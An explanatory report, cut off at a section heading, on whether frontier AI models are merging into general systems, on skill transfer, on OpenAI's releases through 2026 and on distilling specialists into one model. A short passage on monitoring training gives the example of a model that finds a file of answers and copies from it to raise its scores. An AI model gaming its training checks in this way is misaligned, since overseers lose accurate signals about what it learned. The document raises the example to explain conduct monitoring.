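# Whether frontier AI models are becoming general systems, and whether skills transfer between tasks

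## Three separate claims and what would count as evidence for each

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A specialist model is trained mostly in one field or kind of task, such as programming. A general model is a single set of weights meant to serve many fields. Developers increasingly present their best models as general. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI went further in September 2026, saying that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence.

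General models are fairly recent. Well into the 2010s, a team working on language usually trained one model per task. With pretraining, a team instead trained one network on a large body of text, then fine-tuned a copy for each task by training it further on examples of that task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) recast every language task as text in and text out. Its network, T5, could translate or summarise depending on a few words at the start of the input, though it did best when each task had its own fine-tuned copy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which could take on a task without fine-tuning, from an instruction and typically 10 to 100 examples in its input. It scored 71.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA, matching or beating the best fine-tuned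 models that also answered from memory. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) went beyond text with Gato, a single network that captioned images, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm. GPT-6 Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications.

Discussion of these models often conflates three claims. The merging claim is that developers are replacing specialist models with single general ones. The transfer claim is that training on one skill improves unrelated skills. The claim about AI used in training is that developers now use AI models to monitor training runs and produce training material for later models.

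A single announcement can make two of these claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a programming model that combines the coding skill of one predecessor with the reasoning and professional knowledge of another, "together in one model", and then calls it "instrumental in creating itself". On the transfer claim, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that Anthropic does not try to teach every skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, but collects many varied tasks so that the model will generalise. Amodei compared this to the step from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a wide scrape of the web. Patel was puzzled that companies build training tasks for individual programs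 such as Slack if models can pick up new tools as they go. Building many tasks is not evidence either way, since a developer would want them whether or not it expected transfer.

### How each claim can hold without the others

Suppose a developer trains one network on maths problems and French translation, and it ends up exactly as good at each as two separate networks would have been. The network can do both tasks, but no skill has transferred between them. A model can be general simply because its training covered everything. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described to Patel (2026) a large-scale version of this, in which AI becomes extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or a training environment but never really generalises. Millidge thought this unlikely and said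 that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

In Gato, a merged model, skills transferred between some tasks but not others. It scored more than halfway between random play and an expert on over 450 of 604 tasks. To test whether training on some tasks helped with others, Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, pretrained smaller versions of the network on different mixtures of the remaining data, and trained each version on a limited number of demonstrations of the held-out task. On two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and a robotic assembly job, the version pretrained on all the remaining data learned best. On an apple-gathering task in a simulated 3D world, adding other data to data from the same family of worlds brought no visible benefit. On the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one. Pretraining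 on text and images alone hurt performance on the assembly task.

T5 is evidence that skills can transfer from pretraining even when separate specialist models outperform a single general one. Raffel and colleagues compared copies of a model fine-tuned separately for each task with one training run on all the tasks mixed together. The separate copies scored 71.4 against 67.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and 39.8 against 36.3 on English-to-French translation. They scored higher even though the mixed run could use a different saved snapshot for each task. But skills learned from ordinary text did carry over to the tests. When the team removed the plain text from a pretraining mixture and kept only the supervised tasks, the SuperGLUE score after fine-tuning fell from 71.0 to 65.4. The best arrangement in 2019 was therefore a set of specialist models that shared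 the same pretraining.

AI can also supply training data for a narrow model. The Gato team trained a specialist on 51 Atari games, using only recordings of other AI agents playing. It beat the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. Conversely, Microsoft AI (2026) aimed for what it calls broad predictive competence in its MAI-Thinking-1 model, but kept text written by language models out of pretraining and tried to remove such text from the data it collected.

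### How a model learns maths

The stages of training are easiest to follow with one example: a developer who wants a model that is good at competition maths.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Formally, training raises the sum of log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁) over all positions l in the text, where p is the probability the network gives to the token that came next. The text includes textbooks and forum answers, so the base model can already do some maths. Some developers add a middle stage of training, as Microsoft AI did to emphasise science, maths and coding before reinforcement learning.

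Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model problems with worked solutions, and the model learns to imitate them. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that usually only the solution's tokens count. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts at a problem without being shown a worked solution. A verifier (a program or another model) scores the attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Maths suits RL because answers are easy to check. Amodei said RL started with maths competitions, then moved to code and later to many other tasks.

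Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. For example, a small model might learn maths from solutions that a larger one wrote. Reed and colleagues used distillation to combine specialists. They trained a separate expert for each of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained one small network on the experts' pooled recorded experience. That network succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. The experiment is an example of AI-made training material, and its result is evidence for merging but not evidence that any of the 50 tasks helped another.

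### Near, far and negative transfer

Transfer from task A to task B is the score on B after training on A, minus the score on B before. The maths-trained model shows near transfer if it improves on a different maths exam, and far transfer if it improves at drafting contracts. The difference can also be negative, and Raffel and colleagues use "negative transfer" for cases where doing well on one task hinders another. Forgetting is the narrower case in which later training destroys an ability that the base model had. In the Gato experiments, Boxing and the assembly task show negative transfer without forgetting, because the network had never learned either task and earlier training made it worse at learning them.

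Experiments from 2026 show all of these outcomes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used RL to train a model to predict how a command line responds to commands. The model's score on that task rose by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on tool calls, three kinds of environment that this stage of training had left out. The paper interprets this as general knowledge of how environments behave. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which would also fit a simpler change, such as a better way of answering that all four tests reward. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on puzzles brought the puzzle score to about 30%, while training on other fields improved it little or not at all. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), identical maths training moved two base models' scores in opposite directions on many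 tasks outside maths.

Psychologists have argued about what counts as "far" transfer since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice carries over only to the extent that two situations share elements. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) identifies nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and calls it misguided to estimate a single effect size. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* could identify no official method for deciding whether a test is near or far. Even with rough categories, the results in humans are fairly clear. *Cognitive Training* pools 14 meta-analyses of training in working memory, music, chess and video games, with 21,968 participants. Near transfer occurred, but far transfer was negligible and vanished once the analysis ruled out placebo effects and publication bias. These results don't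 show how neural networks behave, but they are a good reason to ask what the comparison group was whenever far transfer is claimed.

Transfer is harder to judge in language models than in chess pupils, because a task that looks remote from the maths problems may resemble something the model read in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its examples or recognises a pattern it has already seen, and they flagged several tests whose contents might have been in the training text. Pretraining may also explain the puzzle result. *When Domains Interact* hypothesises that puzzles were rare in pretraining, so the model had little for other training to bring out.

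### Four meanings of "one system"

In April 2026, OpenAI's Romain Huet said there would be no separate GPT-5.5-Codex because, since GPT-5.4, OpenAI had "unified Codex and the main model into a single system" (Willison, 2026). This statement could mean at least four things.

It could mean a single product name, from which a customer can't tell how many models are in use. It could also mean a router, which sends each request to one of several models, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025. A developer may route requests even when it advertises one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it warned that it might automatically send some requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2.

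"System" could mean one set of weights, which the merging claim requires. A post in the forum thread *GPT-5.4 Pro and Thinking are here!* appears to quote OpenAI describing GPT-5.4 as "a single frontier model", which is closer to this meaning than "system" is. Models can share a design without sharing weights. Reed and colleagues pointed out that researchers had long used the same network architecture and settings for many games while training new weights for each.

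Finally, it could mean that different skills share machinery inside the weights. This isn't guaranteed, since a network could in principle use one group of weights for maths and another for French. When Reed and colleagues plotted Gato's averaged internal activity for 11 tasks, mixed image-and-text data largely overlapped with plain text, while tasks that involved actions formed separate clusters. This is weak evidence, though, because averaging the activity and flattening it into a plot loses detail. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a more direct method. It breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, finds those that training is likely to shift, and uses them to predict which other fields will change. The method was built for supervised fine-tuning, and its predictions correlated poorly with changes in other subjects when tested on a model that had learned maths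 through reinforcement learning. Shared machinery might explain transfer, but a developer can merge models without it.

### Two meanings of "monitoring training"

Developers monitor the health of a run to check whether the training is working. In the maths example, an AI agent might watch for a failed machine, a sudden jump in error, or a verifier that marks correct fractions wrong. Developers can also monitor conduct, which means checking how the model gets its scores. For example, the model may have found a file of answers and started copying from it. Health checks could easily miss this, since copying would raise the scores.

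OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex is mostly about the health of the training run. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the run and to track patterns throughout. Codex also built tools that let them study how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. This comes closer to examining conduct, but the announcement mentions no search for cheating or deception.

Most information about how developers use AI in training comes from the developers themselves, who have products to sell. Outsiders can at least test whether models are capable of such work. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a test from the company Scale AI that gave 13 frontier models 45 tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data and building evaluators. Each task starts from a working baseline, and the score is the share of the distance to the best possible result that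 the model covers. If the best possible accuracy is 100%, a model that raises accuracy from 11% to 74% has covered 63 of 89 points, or 71%. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Where the best possible result is defined as zero prediction error, which no model of real text can reach, even excellent work scores low. The test also measures only what a model achieves on its own, whereas a developer could benefit greatly from a model that only finds bugs.

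### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release records: which models a developer offers, and under what names | Merging | One name can cover several models |
| Training reports: accounts of data and stages | Merging; AI used in training | Developers choose what to publish |
| Head-to-head tests of specialist and general models | Merging | The models often differ in size and data too |
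| Statistics on whether scores in different fields rise together | Transfer, indirectly | More data and computing power can raise every score at once |
| Controlled training experiments | Transfer | Most use models far smaller than the frontier |
| Theory of why skills help or hinder each other | Transfer | A possible mechanism may not be the actual one |
| Developers' disclosures about their own use of AI | AI used in training | The source has an interest, and outsiders can rarely check |
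| Tests of AI models on AI-research tasks | AI used in training | They measure ability, not use |

Controlled experiments are the most direct evidence on transfer, because the researcher changes the training data and holds the rest fixed, but they need the right comparison. In an early experiment, Raffel and colleagues pretrained T5 on plain text and a mixture of tasks, left one task out each time, and then fine-tuned on the missing task. The model scored 82.0 on GLUE, an older set of language tests, against 83.1 when no task was left out. On SuperGLUE it scored 71.7 against 71.0. Pretraining on plain text alone, followed by the same fine-tuning, gave 83.3 and 71.4. On these tests, then, the other tasks added almost nothing to what the model had learned from text, so the small effect of leaving a task out is not evidence that the others had prepared the model for it.

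## What developers' release records show about merging

OpenAI's releases from August 2025 to November 2026 are a useful test of the claim that models are merging, because the company began that period with several models under one name and a stated plan to combine them. It combined its programming models with its general reasoning models, and later its quick chat model with its slower one. But it also began to offer different models for chat and for longer work, and it still releases specialist models for security and biology.

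### GPT-5 as a router

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and replaced five older models as the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as "a unified system" made of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking, and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it would need, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over, so the name GPT-5 covered at least four models. Another variant, GPT-5 pro, reasoned for even longer than GPT-5 thinking.

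OpenAI planned to integrate these abilities into a single model "in the near future". The two main models differed in how long they thought, not in field. By December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI also had a separate line of programming models, called Codex. It then had two divisions to remove, one between quick and slow models and one between programming and everything else, and it removed the programming division first.

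### The GPT-5.3-Codex scores as a test of merging

The two models that GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to combine, in February 2026, were GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2. If it did, it should score about as well as the better of the two on every test. OpenAI published these results:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
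| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 81.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (security) | 77.6% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 64.7% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| GDPval (office and professional work) | 70.9% | no score | 70.9% |

GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as making presentations and spreadsheets. Its score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties a professional's. On OSWorld-Verified, people score about 72%.

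The merger appears to have worked. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2 on office work and beat GPT-5.2-Codex on all three programming tests, though by only 0.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It also made gains that merging alone would not predict. It scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, where neither predecessor scored above 38.2%. More training on computer use could explain that gain, and so could transfer, if skill at programming helped the model to operate a desktop. The security score is easier to explain, because this was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities.

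These results are also an easy test of merging. The two predecessors scored within two points of each other on all five tests that both took, so a merged model had little specialist skill to lose. GPT-5.2-Codex may have been much weaker at office work, but OpenAI gave no GDPval score for it. The tie at 70.9% is also not an entirely equal comparison, because GPT-5.3-Codex ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, while GPT-5.2 ran at the lower "high". GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex at equal effort.

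A month later, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 included further scores for the same models, and the results for office work were less consistent. On an internal test of spreadsheet modelling for investment banking, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 68.4%. On FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 54.0%, below GPT-5.2's 59.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have improved on GPT-5.2 in some office skills and got worse in others.

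In its March announcement, OpenAI also raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on OSWorld-Verified from 64.7% to 74.0%, which it attributed to a new setting that preserves the original resolution of images. It now listed GPT-5.2 at 47.3%, so the gap between the two models stayed at about 27 points. GPT-5.3-Codex's advantage looks robust, but the absolute scores depend heavily on how OpenAI connects a model to the screen.

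These records cannot separate the effect of merging from the effect of better training. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train three copies of one base model for the same amount: one on programming data, one on general data, and one on both. But OpenAI had more time to improve its data and methods for GPT-5.3-Codex than for either predecessor, and its engineers also adapted the harness, the software through which the model uses files and tools. A newer programming specialist with the same advantages might have scored higher on the programming tests.

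### GPT-5.4 and the end of the separate coding line

OpenAI brought its coding line into its main series with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It described GPT-5.4 as its first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the new version number reflected that jump and would make it simpler to choose a model in Codex.

Its largest gain was in office work. It scored 83.0% on GDPval, against 70.9% for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 again ran at a somewhat lower reasoning effort. It scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, slightly above GPT-5.3-Codex's 56.8%, and 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex's 77.3%. Its 56.0% on FinanceAgent was still below GPT-5.2's 59.5%. Differences this small may be chance. Someone who wanted a model only for command-line work had no clear reason, apart from speed, to prefer the merged one.

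It is unclear whether OpenAI's general line absorbed its coding line or the reverse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*, there had been no GPT-5.3 Thinking, only the Codex variant, so for that month OpenAI's newest reasoning model was its programming model. OpenAI had already written in February that its effort to build the best coding agent had become the foundation for a more general collaborator. By that account, the merger was at least partly a coding model becoming a general one. This would be consistent with skills transferring between tasks, but it would be equally consistent with OpenAI adding office tasks to the coding model's training.

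OpenAI still kept its quick and slow models separate. It had released GPT-5.3 Instant, the default chat model, two days before GPT-5.4, and said that users could expect its Instant and Thinking models "to evolve at different speeds". 9to5Mac's timeline of OpenAI's releases also lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant as separate models. So the merger Huet described in his April statement, which Willison posted, covered programming and not the whole range.

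### One model for quick and slow answers, and a new split

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to name its models by size. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three in June: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. The number stands for the generation and the name for a "capability tier", and each tier can advance on its own schedule. A million tokens of output cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna. All three are general models. For example, OpenAI reported results for all three on the same security test rather than reserving that field for one of them. The models differ in safeguards as well as size, because OpenAI matched the safeguards to each model's abilities.

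OpenAI merged ChatGPT's quick and slow models in August 2026, one day short of a year after it launched GPT-5. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, for Plus and Pro subscribers, "the same model now powers both Instant responses and deeper reasoning". A slider replaced the choice between models. Free users got Luna, with a button to make it think for longer. This was the integration OpenAI had promised in 2025, although it used two sizes of model instead of one.

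The update also left Sol with two versions under the same name. OpenAI had tuned the new one for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's Chat section. The other continued to power Codex and Work, the section of ChatGPT that produces documents and carries out longer tasks. The versions differed in the kind of use OpenAI had tuned them for, not in size or, strictly speaking, in field, since people ask about code and law in Chat too.

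This division has lasted into the GPT-6 family. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and presented it in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* as the state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. That is a strong case of one model leading in many fields, but Astra did not replace the other models. When GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna arrived in Work and Codex on 22 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) described them as "separate from the models available in Chat". GPT-6.1 Sol followed in Work and Codex a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra in late October.

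On 7 October, GPT-6 appeared in the Chat section as a single name for three models. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol, free users got GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Depending on the settings, a subscriber who asked the same question in Chat and in Work that month could therefore get answers from GPT-6 Sol in Chat and GPT-6.1 Sol in Work, or from Astra in both.

GPT-6.2 followed the same pattern in November. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), an entry in a software directory, describes Sol as the everyday model for coding and agents, at a quarter of the price of the larger Astra. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version of Sol a week later, optimised for everyday conversation in the Chat tab. OpenAI now has one model for both programming and office work and a separate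 one for ordinary conversation.

### Specialists that OpenAI still releases

In security, OpenAI has moved back toward separate models since it ended the coding line. It released a restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in spring 2026. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that by August OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security organisations had two tiers, with the more advanced model only in the higher one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* followed on 5 November. OpenAI trained this model to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities and to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

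OpenAI calls GPT-Rosalind its specialised model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) records that it left research preview in September 2026 and is available to approved organisations worldwide. On genomics tasks it used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document from 30 October, covers the next version. The version numbers follow those of the general models, which suggests that OpenAI makes each Rosalind by training a general model further. If so, OpenAI merges skills into a general model and then makes specialised models from it.

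A capable model could help someone do serious harm in either of these fields, and OpenAI restricts access to both specialists. A company might keep a separate model to control who uses it, even if a general model could do the same job. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework, and that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful security capabilities. Astra, OpenAI's best general model, was evidently also very good at security. However, Rosalind's lower token use suggests that specialisation brings at least some practical benefit in biology.

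OpenAI also has separate models for speech and images. It added GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip to ChatGPT's voice mode in October 2026. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI (2026) released in September, generates and edits pictures. These models exist because GPT-6.2 Sol can read images but writes only text. ChatGPT can let users switch between talking, drawing and programming in one app without using a single model for all three.

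### Other developers, and Qwen's reversal

Other developers faced the same choice between one model and two for quick and slow answers, and they decided differently in 2025. In February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer at once or reason at length first. Alibaba's Qwen team also combined the two in Qwen3 in April. But in July it abandoned the hybrid design and announced that it would train "instruct" models, which answer directly, separately from "thinking" models to get the best quality from each. The Chinese company DeepSeek had separate models for quick answers (V3) and reasoning (R1), but in August it released V3.1, which offered both modes in one set of weights.

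Qwen's decision is the clearest case of a leading developer concluding that a merger had made its model worse in some way. The separate models scored higher than the hybrid, but Qwen had also trained them further, so the split may not explain the whole gain. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with its predecessors has the same flaw, though it favours merging. Both companies released a better model and credited this at least partly to how they had combined or separated skills. Qwen also split its model by style of answering rather than by field, and both new models still handled maths, code and general questions.

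Meta's record on programming resembles OpenAI's. In 2023 it released Code Llama, a programming version of Llama 2, but it released no such version of Llama 3 in 2024. Google has kept a specialist model for controlling robots. Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, started from the general Gemini 2.0 and added robot actions as an output. Like Rosalind, this specialist depends on a general model, so specialists are not by themselves evidence that general training has failed.

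### What names and announcements leave open

Readers can infer little about a model's weights from a name such as "Sol". OpenAI has confirmed that the Chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the Work and Codex version, but a developer can produce such a difference in several ways. For example, it could train one copy a little further on conversations, which would leave two nearly identical sets of weights, or train the two separately from an early stage, which would produce quite different models. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* reported that GPT-5.6 was the last OpenAI model with its architecture. If that is right, OpenAI kept the name "Sol" for GPT-6 even though the architecture changed.

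A model's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether developers have merged two models into one. OpenAI wanted the August slider to feel as though the model was taking extra time, not as though the user had switched models. One set of weights would produce that feeling, but so would a router over two models with the same tone. Technical details can sometimes help. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol's knowledge ends two weeks later than Astra's, which suggests that the two did not learn from exactly the same data, but doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained one partly on the other's outputs.

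Outsiders can check much more when a developer publishes the weights, as Qwen and DeepSeek did with their hybrid models. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.1, run both modes, and confirm that they use the same weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-6. Even published weights don't show whether the developer trained one network on everything from the start or trained several specialists and combined them afterwards.

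## How separate specialists are combined into one set of weights

Developers have three main ways to get skills from several fields into one set of weights. They can run reinforcement learning (RL) on all the fields together. They can train a specialist for each field and distil the specialists into a single student. Or they can train the specialists and combine their weights by arithmetic, with no further training. In 2026, many technical reports from developers that publish their models' weights describe training specialists first.

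### Reinforcement learning on several fields at once

Mixed-field RL starts from one model, with a set of problems and a verifier for each field. Each training batch contains problems from several fields, and each field's verifier scores the model's attempts at that field's problems. This produces a single general model without training any specialists.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes a single training stage that covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, and a model to grade more open-ended answers against a rubric for each prompt. It combined the three areas because a model that learns them one after another can forget the earlier ones.

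The typical failure is uneven progress. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. A field can also fall behind because it gets too few problems. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on five fields at once, with instruction following making up 19% of the problems. The model scored 39.8 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while a specialist scored 49.0. Its progress in instruction following depended mainly on how many such problems it had seen, because training on the other fields didn't help. Much of the gap may therefore come from too little practice rather than harm from the other fields.

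### Training specialists and distilling them

In the second route, a developer trains several copies of one base model, each on a different field, usually with RL. The developer then trains a student model, which normally starts from the same base, to behave like the maths specialist on maths problems, the coding specialist on code, and so on.

Before the mixed RL stage of V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in six fields: maths, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It also trained specialists for writing and question answering. The specialists generated training data, and a single student model learned to imitate it through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the student performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and the mixed RL stage then effectively closed the gap. V3.2 therefore used two of the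 three routes in sequence, first imitation of specialists and then mixed RL.

A student trained to imitate fixed text learns only from situations that the specialists got into. When it later writes on its own, it may make an error that no specialist would have made and have no example of how to continue. On-policy distillation addresses this known weakness by having the student write the answers while a specialist, as the teacher, evaluates every token.

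Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. After an initial round of SFT, it trained teachers for search, coding, general tool use, maths, general reasoning and safety. In the final stage, the student answered problems from all these fields, and training lowered the following quantity:

loss = average over the answer's tokens of log(student probability / teacher probability)

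Both probabilities are for the token the student wrote, given the problem and everything written so far. The problem's field determines which teacher is used. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.3, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69, so training makes that token less likely. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.4 instead, the logarithm would be about −0.69 and training would make the token more likely. The loss, averaged over everything the student might write, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

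The method gives the student a signal at every token, whereas ordinary RL typically gives one score for a whole answer. Xiaomi combined the two by adding a term for whether the answer was correct. This term rewards correct answers even where the teacher would have failed, which matters when the student outperforms its teacher.

Later reports vary the recipe:

- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the mixed RL stage of V3.2 entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The loss compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only the one the student wrote, because estimates from single tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning.
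- The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model with 250 billion weights. The distillation loss was the whole objective, with no added reward for correct answers.
- *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a small model for engineering, used four teachers and the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. This mostly penalises a student for neglecting what the teacher would write, while Xiaomi's loss mostly penalises it for writing what the teacher would not.
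- The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents, describes teachers with 4 billion weights and a student with only 0.8 billion. The student started from a model that the team had already merged.

On-policy distillation can fail if the teacher is too unlike the student. *MOPD* (2026), which presents the method used for MiMo-V2-Flash, reports that training was smooth when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. With a larger outside model as the teacher, training became progressively less stable, and one version collapsed around step 18. The student can also improve faster in some fields than in others, as in mixed RL, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) studies how to balance the updates from each field. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the developer still has to decide which teacher handles a problem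 and how much influence it has. For its later MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that this copy keeps the student close to its existing behavior on prompts where the other teachers would pull it toward unfamiliar behavior.

### How close students come to their teachers

Xiaomi published scores for the student before and after distillation, alongside the best teacher for each test. On seven of the twelve tests, the best teacher was a separately trained model:

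| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Student minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
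| Tau2-Bench, telecom part | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The student roughly matched its teachers on six of the seven benchmarks. Most of the leads are under one point and could easily be chance. But on BrowseComp, the student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points that had separated it from the teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* nevertheless claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every field. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one of the seven teachers that came from SFT rather than RL. It may have differed more from the student, which would fit the instability with outside teachers.

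On the other five tests, no specialist beat the student's score from before distillation, so these results mainly show side effects. The largest were on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, where the student gained 4.1 points on hard prompts and lost 3.9 on creative writing.

Students trained without an added reward for correct answers seem to match their teachers but not surpass them. Wu and colleagues distilled five specialists into one student using only the teachers' probabilities. With 4 billion weights, the student averaged 63.3 over eight tests, compared with 63.9 for the specialists, each tested in its own field. With 8 billion weights, the averages were 53.2 and 53.8.

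On-policy distillation may not be necessary to get this close. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) compared it with plain SFT on the specialists' successful attempts. On a mix of maths, instruction following and agent work, a student with 8 billion weights achieved 98.2% of the specialists' gains over the base model with SFT and 97.9% with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for SFT. With three agent specialists, where the student must act in a live environment, on-policy distillation used 23 times as much compute as SFT.

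Xie and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured on-policy distillation because they had not tuned SFT properly. *Open-MOPD*, for example, reported scores of 25.7 for SFT and 31.2 for on-policy distillation. When Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rates and trained the SFT student only on successful attempts, SFT scored 32.1 and on-policy distillation scored 32.6.

On-policy distillation's one clear advantage in these experiments was that it better preserved the student's abilities outside the trained fields. When specialists with 8 billion weights taught a student with 1.7 billion to do agent tasks, the on-policy student lost 3.3 points on tests outside those fields, while the SFT student lost 14.8. SFT recovered 99.3% of the gains and on-policy distillation only 73.3%, but a developer who cares about a model's general abilities might accept the lower recovery.

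Developers still combine specialists in different ways. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as using on-policy distillation, and Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) explores reusing the specialists' recorded attempts, because generating new ones takes so much compute on long tasks.

### Adding up changes to the weights

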